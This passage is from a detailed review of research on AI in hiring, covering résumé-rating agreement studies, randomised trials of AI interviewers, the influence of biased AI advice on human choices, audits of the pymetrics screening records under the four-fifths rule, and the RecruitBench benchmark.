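Agreement among the students averaged a kappa of 0.79. Their inexperience probably doesn't explain the gap, because three industry experts who rated 60 of the résumés agreed closely with the students.

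The researchers then read the cases in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and recorded 595 reasons for the differences. Of these, 415 were that the students and GPT-4 had used different scoring rules. For example, if a job required no certifications and the applicant had none, the students gave a 3 and GPT-4 gave a 1. The students had met to agree on such rules for each job, but nobody had given them to the model.

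Only 35 of the differences came from what the researchers call hallucinations, such as misreading a job that required a bachelor's degree as requiring only high school. Some of the other differences came from poor judgement by the model. For example, it dismissed a construction safety certificate as irrelevant to managing construction projects.

Better instructions closed part of the gap. On 198 of the disputed résumés, a prompt with explicit steps and an example rating raised the number of exact matches from 34 to 122 for certifications, but only from 65 to 68 for work experience. A tester should give a model the rules that the human raters used before concluding that it judges badly.

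Vaishampayan and colleagues also compared rating gaps between groups. The students' ratings of work experience differed by 0.77 standard deviations between Asian and White applicants, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4. For certifications, the gender gap was 0.38 in GPT-4's ratings and 0.03 in the students'. Because the applicants were real, these gaps may reflect differences in qualifications as well as bias.

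### A company's ideal candidate

*You Are Rejected!* compared models' verdicts with a company's choices, using a 216-statement personality questionnaire for software engineers. Applicants rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 9, and the company's reference answers describe its ideal candidate. Nine models acting as human-resources managers judged those answers and eight other sets written by language models.

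They rejected nobody. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended all nine candidates, while the other seven models expressed reservations about the company's own ideal candidate.

Those reservations may reflect taste more than incompetence. The ideal candidate disagrees with "I want to become a leader" and "I am a perfectionist", but another employer might not want those answers. The prompt named the job but didn't include this company's preferences. The study also has no evidence that people who answer like the ideal candidate do the job better.

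The lack of rejections is more worrying, although the researchers didn't write any candidate to be clearly unsuitable. Two human volunteers also took the questionnaire. One volunteer's answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the company's and the other's only 0.07, yet both got the same verdict, "Recommend with Reservations". Each model judged each candidate only once, so the study can't show how stable these verdicts were.

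### What each judge gives weight to

An AI agent and a human recruiter can pick the same applicant for different reasons, then disagree about the next one. A factorial design uncovers those reasons by testing every combination of attributes. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, by researchers at the freelance marketplace Malt, paired each of 10,800 invented developer profiles with each of 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each of the 172,800 pairs three times on a ten-point scale. Because each attribute appears equally often with every other, its weight can be measured by comparing the average scores of profiles with and without it.

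Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the platform by 1.2, having unrelated skills by 0.7, and wanting to work remotely on an on-site project by 0.5. Freelancers who asked for less than the client was offering also lost points, apparently because the model treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience. Women's and Arabic names had almost no effect on average.

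Under these weights, a beginner with the right skills and an excellent track record loses 2.25 points, while an experienced developer with unrelated skills and no track record loses 1.9, so Gemini would narrowly prefer the experienced developer. Many recruiters would presumably choose the beginner, and comparing their weights with Gemini's would show that they disagree about how much experience matters.

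The researchers propose giving recruiters the same kind of test as the AI, but the study doesn't include this comparison. Recruiters would know that the profiles were invented, but their ratings would determine which real freelancers the platform recommended to them, so they would have a reason to answer honestly. Recruiters and the AI would need to see the profiles in the same format, because Gemini relied more on skills and on demographic traits when it compared profiles side by side.

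Malt's researchers also leave open whether a model should share recruiters' preferences. If recruiters turned out to mark down applicants with Arabic names, a model that ignored names would agree with the recruiters less often but treat applicants more fairly.

### Agreement is not correctness

The main objection to all these comparisons is that recruiters are often wrong. A recruiter who judges as accurately as a good structured interview picks the better of two random applicants about 64% of the time, so a perfect model would agree with the recruiter on only about 64% of pairs. A model that copied the recruiter's every choice would agree on all of them but be wrong as often as the recruiter. A tester who selected for agreement would therefore prefer the copy to the perfect model.

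Recruiters' biases also make their choices an unreliable standard for judging an AI. *Can AI Judge You?* notes that, because employers have discriminated in the past, human evaluations aren't guaranteed to be appropriate. It also cites research linking shorter employee tenure to managers overriding test-based hiring recommendations. In such cases, an AI's disagreement with the manager may be a good sign.

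When nobody can observe the outcome, agreement among experts is still evidence of which applicant is better. Suppose five recruiters each pick the better of two applicants 64% of the time and make independent mistakes. If all five choose the same applicant, the odds that they are right are (0.64 ÷ 0.36)⁵, or about 18 to 1, which is a 95% chance. They would all agree on only about 11% of random pairs, so the tester would need many pairs to find enough unanimous ones.

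The 95% is too optimistic because recruiters share some of their mistakes. Two interviewers with independent mistakes would agree on about 54% of pairs of candidates. Real interviewers who see candidates separately agree on about 64.5%, so they seem to share preferences that have nothing to do with job performance. If all five recruiters distrust career gaps, their unanimous verdict may reflect only that distrust.

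Agreement among recruiters is most useful when it is based on an essential requirement, such as a nurse's licence. Testers can also use it to check planted résumés. For *Can AI Judge You?*, fifteen experts reviewed the job descriptions and résumé pairs to see whether the intended order of qualifications made sense.

Models may also do better on cases where people can agree on an answer. The annotators in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* agreed little overall, but the model rejected 94.7% of the candidates whom their consensus labelled as mismatches. This figure means little without a matching one for candidates whom the experts agree to accept. If the model disagrees with the consensus, someone should read the application before counting the model's decision as a mistake.

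### Recruiters who have seen the AI's advice

Human judgement is an independent check only if the AI hasn't influenced it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested for such influence with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each task showed a job and five male candidates. Four were qualified, with résumés of similar quality, and one was unqualified. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview.

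Each participant did the task four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real models. Choosing three qualified candidates meant taking both from one group and only one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose both White candidates for well-paid jobs.

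| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed the moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted the severely biased advice only a little. For poorly paid jobs, they followed the severely biased advice about 85% of the time. Some people who rated the advice as poor still followed it. For well-paid jobs, when the advice was severely biased against White candidates, this group was 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates than when they had no advice.

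The University of Washington reported that bias in the experiment dropped 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. The evidence for this is weak, because the test's overall effect depended on the type of job and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI into hiring someone worse. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the other four were about equally good, so following its advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. The participants also weren't professional recruiters. Wilson and colleagues excluded from the analysis the 345 of 2,300 tasks in which participants chose the unqualified candidate.

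*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a European Commission experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task. One AI system used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while another ignored both traits. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, even though the researchers had told them which one might lead them to discriminate. The systems were simple statistical models, not language models, but the result suggests that expertise and a warning aren't enough to make people a reliable check on an AI's choices.

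Some high agreement figures are hard to interpret. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that recruiters agreed with a language model on 924 of 927 judgements about how well candidates fitted a vacancy. But the recruiters saw the model's answer before recording their own, and they gave feedback only on selected candidates. The researchers therefore describe the figure as operational agreement, not accuracy against an independent standard. It could mean that the model was nearly always right or that the recruiters accepted answers they wouldn't have reached alone.

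An employer can measure how much the AI's advice influences recruiters by hiding it on a random sample of applications until the recruiter has decided. If recruiters agree with the AI 97% of the time when they see its advice and 70% when they don't, the advice accounts for most of the agreement beyond chance. Vaishampayan and colleagues suggest having people rate résumés independently, then review the ones where they and the model disagree substantially. This takes more of the recruiters' time but keeps the AI from influencing their first judgement.

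## Randomised trials with real applicants

A randomised trial can show whether one hiring procedure leads to better results than another, which a comparison with recruiters' choices cannot. Researchers assign applicants to procedures at random, so the groups start out alike on average, and a large difference between them later is probably due to the procedure. Real applicants also want the job, and they prepare, exaggerate and give up as they would with any employer. Researchers can check months later whether those hired are still working.

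Three randomised trials have tested AI in job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared AI with human interviewers for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Aka and colleagues added an AI interview to the search for a junior software developer. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), applicants for American technology jobs recorded answers, which recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored. The AI didn't make the final choice in any of the trials.

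| Trial | What the AI did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Held a spoken interview | A recruiter, using the recording, the transcript and test scores |
| Aka and colleagues | Held an interview and rated the applicant's skills | Recruiters drew up a shortlist, then a hiring manager chose |
| Avery and colleagues | Scored transcripts of recorded answers | Nobody, since the trial compared scores and not hires |

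An agent such as Luna, which ran Andon Labs' shop, both interviews applicants and decides whom to hire. It could be good at one and bad at the other, so a trial of AI interviewers is weak evidence about how well AI agents choose whom to hire.

### AI interviewers and human decisions

PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs between March and June 2025. It found 67,056 eligible and assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human interviewer, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two. The AI spoke to applicants by phone and told them at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

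Per 1,000 applicants, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | 12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | 17% |

These figures include everyone assigned to each group. In the AI group, 5% of interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the software failed. Excluding these applicants would have made the AI's results look better than they were.

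In the latest version of their paper, revised in September, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) again report a 12% rise in offers, along with more job starts and higher retention. They now also report that the hired workers were no less productive. In a survey of the firm's recruiters, only 13% had predicted higher retention with AI interviews, while 48% had predicted lower retention.

The rise in retention came from more people in the AI group starting work. Of those who started, 82% were still there a month later in both groups.

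Of the applicants offered a job after an AI interview, 68% started it, compared with 65% after a human interview. This is some evidence that recruiters weren't just more lenient after AI interviews, since leniency alone would tend to bring in weaker or less committed people. Speed could explain part of the difference, because AI interviews took place much sooner. Applicants in this market often apply to several firms at once, so a faster process may reach them before a rival does.

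Jabarian and Henkel think the AI interviews led to more offers mainly because the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Applicants' answers to the AI also had more of the features associated with offers in human interviews, such as a longer back-and-forth. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody randomised the number of topics.

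Another possible reason is that some of the extra offers went to applicants whom a human recruiter would have ruled out partway through the interview. In the transcripts, recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7%.

The two groups also differed in who judged them. The recruiter who held a human interview also made the decision, while AI interviews were judged from a recording by a recruiter who had not met the applicant and knew that an AI had asked the questions. Where the firm logged interview scores consistently, recruiters gave AI interviews an average of 2.01 out of 3 and their own 1.90. In their decisions, however, they gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when an AI had held the interview. A fourth group, in which one recruiter interviewed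 and another decided from the recording, would show how much of the effect came from the AI and how much from separating the interview from the decision.

PSG had a steady supply of vacancies, so its recruiters accepted anyone above a quality bar. A hotel with one vacancy can't make 12% more offers. It needs to pick the best of several applicants, and this trial didn't test whether an AI interview helps with that.

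PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the trial, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there.

### A trial of 34,000 that rests on 70

The developer trial began with about 37,000 applications. Aka and colleagues removed people who had applied more than once, which left 34,493. They assigned 25,536 to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes and 8,957 to ordinary résumé screening. About 6,400 of the first group completed the interview. Recruiters then picked 35 finalists from each group, and a hiring manager interviewed the finalists without knowing which group each came from.

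Of the 35 finalists from the AI group, 19 passed (54%), against 12 of the 35 from the résumé group (34%). The gap is 20 percentage points, or seven people. Its standard error is roughly

√[(0.54 × 0.46 + 0.34 × 0.66) ÷ 35] = 0.12

or 12 points. The number of applicants doesn't appear in this formula. If ten million people had applied and the manager still had time for 35 from each group, the standard error would still be about 12 points. Halving it would take 140 finalists per group. By contrast, the standard error of the gap in offers in the Philippines was about 0.3 points, because the outcome was known for every applicant.

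The 95% interval for the developer trial runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the true effect could be very large or nothing. The result isn't statistically significant when the six finalists who missed the interview count as failures (p = 0.15), but it is after adjusting for résumé scores, age and gender (p = 0.03).

The revised paper strengthens the case with a second trial of 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Recruiters saw the AI's report for half of the applicants and only the résumé for the rest. About 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed the blind interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it, a gap of 17.5 points with a standard error of 8.5. If the two trials measure roughly the same effect, averaging them by precision gives about 18 points, with an interval from 5 to 32. In that case some effect is likely,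 but 140 finalists in one trial and 70 in the other are too few to estimate its size precisely.

One objection to the first trial is that recruiters could choose their 35 from a much larger group when they used the AI. The best 35 of 25,000 should be better than the best 35 of 9,000 even if the AI's report is worthless. Aka and colleagues simulated this and found that the larger group could account for at most 4.5 of the 20 points. It probably accounts for less, because recruiters ignored people who hadn't completed the AI interview, which left them with fewer candidates than their colleagues had.

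A harder problem is that the AI screen and the final assessment were both interviews. Someone who talks well about code will tend to impress both an AI and a hiring manager, whether or not they write good code. Résumé screening doesn't select for talking well, so its finalists would do worse in the final interview even if they were equally good developers. The AI interview did include a short coding task, so skill at talking is less likely to explain the whole gap.

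The AI ranking also favoured different people from the résumé ranking. Aka and colleagues ranked everyone who completed the interview by AI score and again by résumé score. The third of applicants who rose most under the AI ranking averaged 2.7 years of experience, and the third who fell most averaged 5.6. Those who rose most were also younger (24 against 27) and less likely to have a master's degree. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because someone at the top of the résumé ranking cannot rise. But the direction makes sense if résumé scores reward long careers and AI scores reward correct answers.

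These were all junior technical jobs, and Aka and colleagues expect smaller benefits elsewhere. In older data from the same platform, adding the AI's ratings to résumé information improved predictions of who would pass the final interview, and the improvement was about twice as large for junior jobs as for others. Two of the four researchers had ties to micro1, the company that makes the tool.

### The same interviews, scored by recruiters and software

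Avery and colleagues came closer to comparing recruiters with the commercial tool. They advertised for programmers, web designers and content creators, and 1,019 applicants recorded answers. Four professional recruiters and the tool both rated the same answers on the same criteria, such as communication and adaptability.

The tool turns the answers into text and predicts the ratings that experts would give. It was trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. It isn't an AI agent and doesn't hold a conversation.

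The software's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the recruiters' scores. Recruiters' scores for the same applicants had a correlation of 0.66 with each other. Because recruiters disagreed with each other, even a perfect judge of what they were trying to measure could reach a correlation of only about 0.81 with their scores, so their inconsistency explains only part of the software's disagreement with them. The recruiters also watched or listened to the answers, while the software had only the text.

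The software scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and applicants from underrepresented racial groups (mostly Black and Hispanic) 0.21 higher. It scored men lower than the recruiters did, and also White and Asian applicants as a group. A shortlist based on its scores would have had over ten percentage points more women. Because the applicants gave different answers, the figures can't show whether the software favoured women or the recruiters undervalued them. A correspondence test on the same transcripts would help separate these explanations.

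A year later, Avery and colleagues found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. The software's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a new job or role, who had moved from unemployment into work, and who held a senior position. Software trained to imitate human raters can outperform them because a prediction learned from thousands of ratings leaves out much of what is peculiar to one rater at one time. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of the first answer affected their scores for the rest.

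The result has weaknesses as evidence of good judgement. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the same interview platform. If some of these applicants also applied to employers who relied on the platform's scores, the tool was partly predicting the effects of its own scores. Holding a senior position a year later may only mean that the applicant was already senior. The researchers also did not include the seniority measure in their preregistered plan.

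### Who drops out

An interviewer can judge only the people who turn up. In the same trial, Avery and colleagues randomly varied what applicants had to do next. When they only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. When they had to book a video call with a person, 68% completed it. When they had to record answers to questions on a screen, 40% did. The 68% figure comes from only 94 people, but the drop from 68% to 40% is too large to be due to chance.

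AI itself seems to have had little effect on completion. Telling applicants that software, rather than people, would evaluate their recordings lowered completion by three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio alone lowered it by six points. In a separate survey experiment, people shown an invitation to record answers thought the process was less fair than a live call and guessed that the employer had invited more applicants.

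Strong applicants dropped out at about the same rates as applicants overall, so the employer was left with a much smaller pool of about the same quality. Among the quarter with the highest CV scores, 89% clicked the link, 70% completed the live call and 40% recorded answers. Women were as likely as men to click the link but five percentage points less likely to record answers.

The effect of the smaller pool is easy to estimate. Suppose an employer invites 100 people and hires whoever scores best in an interview with a validity of 0.42. If 68 people complete a live call, the new worker should be about 1.00 standard deviations above the average applicant. If 40 people submit recordings, the figure is 0.91. The recorded interviews would need a validity of about 0.46 to make up the difference, a modest improvement. So heavy drop-out doesn't necessarily lead to a much worse hire, provided the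 best people aren't the ones who leave. An employer who wants ten good people from 100 invitations loses more from drop-out.

In the developer trial, 25% of applicants completed the AI interview. In the Philippines, however, only 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant objected to the AI. Of the applicants there who were offered a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI. The trials differ in what the AI replaced. Everyone in the Philippines trial had to have an interview, and the AI could often hold it straight away. In the developer trial, the alternative was to upload a résumé and wait. The AI interview saved recruiters about 78 hours but took applicants more than 4,000 hours.

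Survey answers are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that 38% of job candidates say they have withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. The survey has no matching figure for human interviews, and candidates may not accurately report why they withdrew.

Letting applicants choose between the AI and a person can also bias a comparison of the two. In the Philippines, those who chose the AI scored lower on the language test than those who chose a person (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6), and slightly lower on reasoning. An employer who offered the choice and then compared the two groups of hires could blame the AI for a difference that existed before the interviews.

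Drop-out can also make an AI interview look better at selecting people than it is. Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn five months after their first trial. In their original analysis, 23% of those who passed the AI interview had found new jobs, against 18% of those with top résumé scores. The gap was 5.9 points before rounding, with a standard error of 2.6. In the revised paper, even people who failed the AI interview found jobs more often (21%) than people who were invited to it but never completed it (16%). Someone willing to spend 40 minutes on one application is probably looking harder for work. The group with top résumé scores didn't have to complete the AI interview, so much of the gap could reflect effort rather than the AI's ability to identify more employable people.

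### How close each outcome comes to a good hire

None of these outcomes is the same as hiring the right person. The table lists them roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Outcome | Trial | Why it could rise without better hires |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | Jabarian and Henkel | Recruiters become more lenient |
| New job elsewhere | Aka and colleagues, Avery and colleagues | Applicants search harder, or other employers share the judge's tastes |
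| Starting the job | Jabarian and Henkel | The employer makes offers faster |
| Passing a blind interview | Aka and colleagues | The finalists are better at interviews |
| Staying for a month | Jabarian and Henkel | The workers have no better offer |
| Productivity | Jabarian and Henkel | The workers get easier tasks or better managers |

An offer is the weakest measure because it is the decision being tested. If an AI accepted everyone, the number of offers would rise sharply. The blind interview is much better in this respect because the manager had no stake in either method, but it is still prone to all the usual errors of interviews.

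The trials also used different measures of success. In the Philippines trial, a worker who left within a month for a better job counted against the interviewer. In the other two trials, finding a new job within a year counted in the judge's favour. Both measures are reasonable for the jobs concerned, but an AI that picked ambitious people could fail on the first and excel on the second.

A month is also very short. It is long enough to reveal someone who never intended to work nights, but a dishonest or careless worker may last much longer. In American call centres, up to 60% of workers leave within a year, so an employer there would learn much more from retention at six or twelve months.

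Productivity is the outcome closest to what employers want. The firm hired more people from the same number of applicants with no visible decline in productivity, which is good news for AI interviews but isn't evidence that the AI group's hires were better workers.

### Trials in which the AI decides

By late 2026, no published trial seems to have let a language model make the final hiring decision for randomly assigned applicants and then followed them into the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, treats the trial in the Philippines as unusually direct evidence on outcomes, but recruiters made the final decisions in that trial. Older software has been allowed to override human decisions. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2020 study by the economist Bo Cowgill in which this affected both whether applicants accepted jobs and how productive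 they were.

Studies of automated decisions by newer models mostly use invented applicants. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tests rules for when an automated interview system has enough evidence to reach a verdict, but models wrote the applicants' answers. The same family of models also produced most of the reference judgements, so agreement with those judgements is weak evidence that the verdicts are right. Gao and Jiang also had no real candidates when they compared single requests to a model with discussions between two copies of it. The copy representing the employer was given only the public advert, without the team's needs or the pay on offer, which a hiring manager would normally know.

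An employer could run the missing trial without letting the agent make every hiring decision. A recruiter and an agent would separately judge each applicant from the same interview and test scores. When they agreed, the employer would do what both recommended. When they disagreed, a coin toss would decide whose recommendation to follow, and the new worker's supervisor wouldn't know which of them had recommended the hire.

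Suppose 1,000 people apply, the recruiter and the agent would each accept 100, and 60 names are on both lists. Then the agent alone would accept 40 people, and the recruiter alone would accept another 40. A coin flip decides whether each of these 80 gets a job, so about 20 from each group are hired. With the 60 on both lists, the employer still hires about 100 people. Comparing the two groups of 20 after six months would show whose judgement was better where they disagreed.

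With groups of 20, though, the trial would reliably detect only a very large gap in job performance, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A firm with PSG's 67,000 applicants would have about 1,300 in each group and could detect a gap as small as 0.11.

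## Records of screening systems in use

After a year in use, a screening system has screened hundreds or thousands of real people, and the employer usually still has the results. These records can show things that tests with invented applicants can't, such as how many women the system rejected for a particular job, whether recruiters followed its recommendations, and how well the people it recommended performed at work. But an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired, so the records can't show which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

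### The applicants nobody hired

Suppose a hotel chain gets 200 applications for reception jobs, and 160 of the applicants would do the job well. The chain's screening software is broken and picks 50 names at random, and the chain hires all 50.

| | Would do well | Would do badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rejected | 120 | 30 | 150 |

The software chooses no better than chance. Its hit rate (40 of 160 good applicants) and its false-alarm rate (10 of 40 bad ones) are both 25%. But the chain sees only the top row, the people it hired, and four out of five of them work out, so a manager could easily conclude that the software is good. Even software that did worse than chance, with only 36 good workers among its 50 picks, would have a success rate of 72%.

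Later hiring stages can make the software look even better than it is. If a manager interviewed the 50 and hired the better half, the manager's judgement would probably raise the success rate.

The missing outcomes can also make good software look useless, because range restriction weakens the correlation between scores and performance, as it does for interviews. They make it hard to test a replacement, too. If a new model would have picked 50 people and the old one accepted only 30 of them, nobody knows how the other 20 would have done.

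The remedy is to let a few rejected applicants through at random, as Sarah Bana, a researcher at Chapman University, recommends in Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about hiring algorithms. Suppose the chain also hires 20 of the 150 rejected applicants at random, and 16 of them do well. That is 80%, the same rate as among accepted applicants, so the software seems to add nothing. Each of the 20 represents 7.5 rejected applicants, so about 16 × 7.5 = 120 of the rejected applicants would have done well. The estimated hit rate is then 40 ÷ (40 + 120), or 25%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 people, but the chain couldn't make one without hiring them.

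The rejected applicants who are hired anyway have to be chosen at random. If a recruiter picks the most promising ones instead, the software will look worse than it is. Supervisors also shouldn't know which of their new workers the software rejected.

If the software is any good, hiring people it rejected will usually give the employer weaker workers. The employer can limit this by sending the randomly chosen few only as far as the interview and comparing their pass rate with that of the software's picks. But the result is then subject to all the usual errors of interviews, and the employer still won't learn how those who fail would have done the job. Bana suggests repeating the test regularly, because the work probably changes faster than the algorithm does.

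### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Comparing how a system treats different groups is easier, because it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the system passes 150 of 300 men (50%) and 72 of 200 women (36%), the impact ratio for women is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

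A low ratio can be an accident when few people apply. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a gap as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant. Their test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A gap is significant if the absolute value of z is at least 1.96. For the 500 men and women above, p is 0.444 and z is 3.1. If the software had passed 15 of 30 men and 9 of 25 women, the ratio would still be 0.72, but z would be 1.0.

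The four-fifths rule gives odd results when selection rates are very high or very low. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, although the software rejects women five times as often as men. If 2% of men and 1.5% of women pass, the ratio is 0.75, below the threshold, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

A low ratio doesn't prove that the software is biased, because the ratio compares different people, while a name-swap audit changes only the name on an application. A good ratio doesn't show that the software chooses well either, since software that picks names at random would pass both tests.

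### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions. Under their agreement with the company, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto the results.

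The applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. These weren't language models, but an employer could analyse an AI agent's decisions in the same way.

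When the researchers pooled all the positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looked fair and was similar to results pymetrics had published earlier. The researchers then looked at each position separately, as American guidelines do. After correcting for testing so many positions at once, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on them, or 10.62%. Without the correction, the figure was 17.6%. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883 positions, or 5.3%.

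The 82 positions attracted many applicants, so they received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If every group applying to the affected positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose one vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

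| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 160 of 200 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Financial analyst | 80 of 200 (40%) | 36 of 150 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 236 of 400 (59%) | 0.98 |

Black applicants have no advantage in either job, yet the ratio for the two jobs combined is close to parity. More of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the software passes most people, and this offsets their low pass rate for the analyst job.

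Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did between occupations in the PNAS study of gender. Bana told Smith that this was roughly the pattern in the pymetrics data, but the paper's figures don't fit that description well, since only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact on White applicants. It seems more likely that combining the positions hid large gaps in some of them because the gaps in the rest were small.

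To prevent this, the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before use. In a study the vendor paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that they had been built to avoid adverse impact. Models can pass such checks and still produce unequal results, perhaps because the people who apply for a job differ from those in the test data. An employer therefore also needs to check the results once a model is in use.

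### Objections to the pymetrics study

In the blog post *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*, the recruiter placementist accepts the finding about pooling but objects that people have treated one vendor's games as representative of all AI hiring. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point in their paper. The objection is fair because software that scores games may differ a lot from software that reads résumés, and nobody has comparable data from other vendors.

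The researchers found that 10% of people who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics were recommended for none of them. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 42%, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. One likely reason is that pymetrics saved each person's gameplay for 330 days and reused it, so similar models produced similar results for an applicant who did badly at the games. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently.

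The blog's author replies that 84% of applicants applied to only one position and 0.02% applied to ten. The headline figure, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all of them, therefore represents about 21 of 522 people. But more than 500,000 people applied at least twice, so the wider pattern is based on many more cases.

A simulation in the paper also partly answers this objection. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. When the simulated applicants applied only for jobs related to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

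None of this affects the result on adverse impact, which doesn't depend on anyone applying twice. But about 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so the researchers expect that they missed some adverse impact, though they can't be sure how those applicants fared. Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States, and the four-fifths rule has no legal force there.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of their paper, says that the tools "increase racial bias". The paper doesn't show an increase, because Bommasani and colleagues didn't compare the software's choices with those the same employers would have made without it.

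The most serious gap for judging competence is that the researchers had no data on job performance. The blog's author argues that pymetrics trained its models to find people who resemble current staff, whether or not those staff were good at their jobs. The worry is reasonable, but the records can't show whether the people pymetrics recommended turned out to be better workers.

### Scoring models on past hiring decisions

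A tester can also give old applications to a new model and compare its scores with what happened to the applicants. Sood's *RecruitBench* does this with 1,594 candidates whom professional recruiters had put forward for 18 jobs at startups. The companies interviewed 31% of them. *RecruitBench* measures a model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random candidate who got an interview higher than a random one who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

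| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best keyword method | 0.545 |
| GPT-5.2 with a basic prompt | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.2 shown similar candidates whom the company had accepted | 0.630 |
| GPT-5.2 told what the hiring manager wanted | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.2 given both | 0.685 |

This was a hard test because recruiters had already removed the obviously unsuitable people. It was also fairly small. The final scores come from 470 candidates, about 140 of whom got an interview, so the 95% interval around 0.685 runs from about 0.63 to 0.74. The same basic prompt reached 0.954 on 26 invented résumés, another sign that invented résumés are much easier to screen than real ones.

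Sood calculated the AUC over all 18 jobs together, which causes another pooling problem. Some companies interviewed 12% of their candidates and others 53%. If every job had about the same number of candidates, a program that knew only each job's interview rate, and nothing about the candidates, would get an AUC of around 0.64. That is not far below the best result, GPT-5.2's 0.685. GPT-5.2 didn't have these rates, but a hiring manager's comments could reveal how picky the company was, so some of its score may come from telling strict companies from lenient ones. Calculating the AUC separately for each job would show whether it does.

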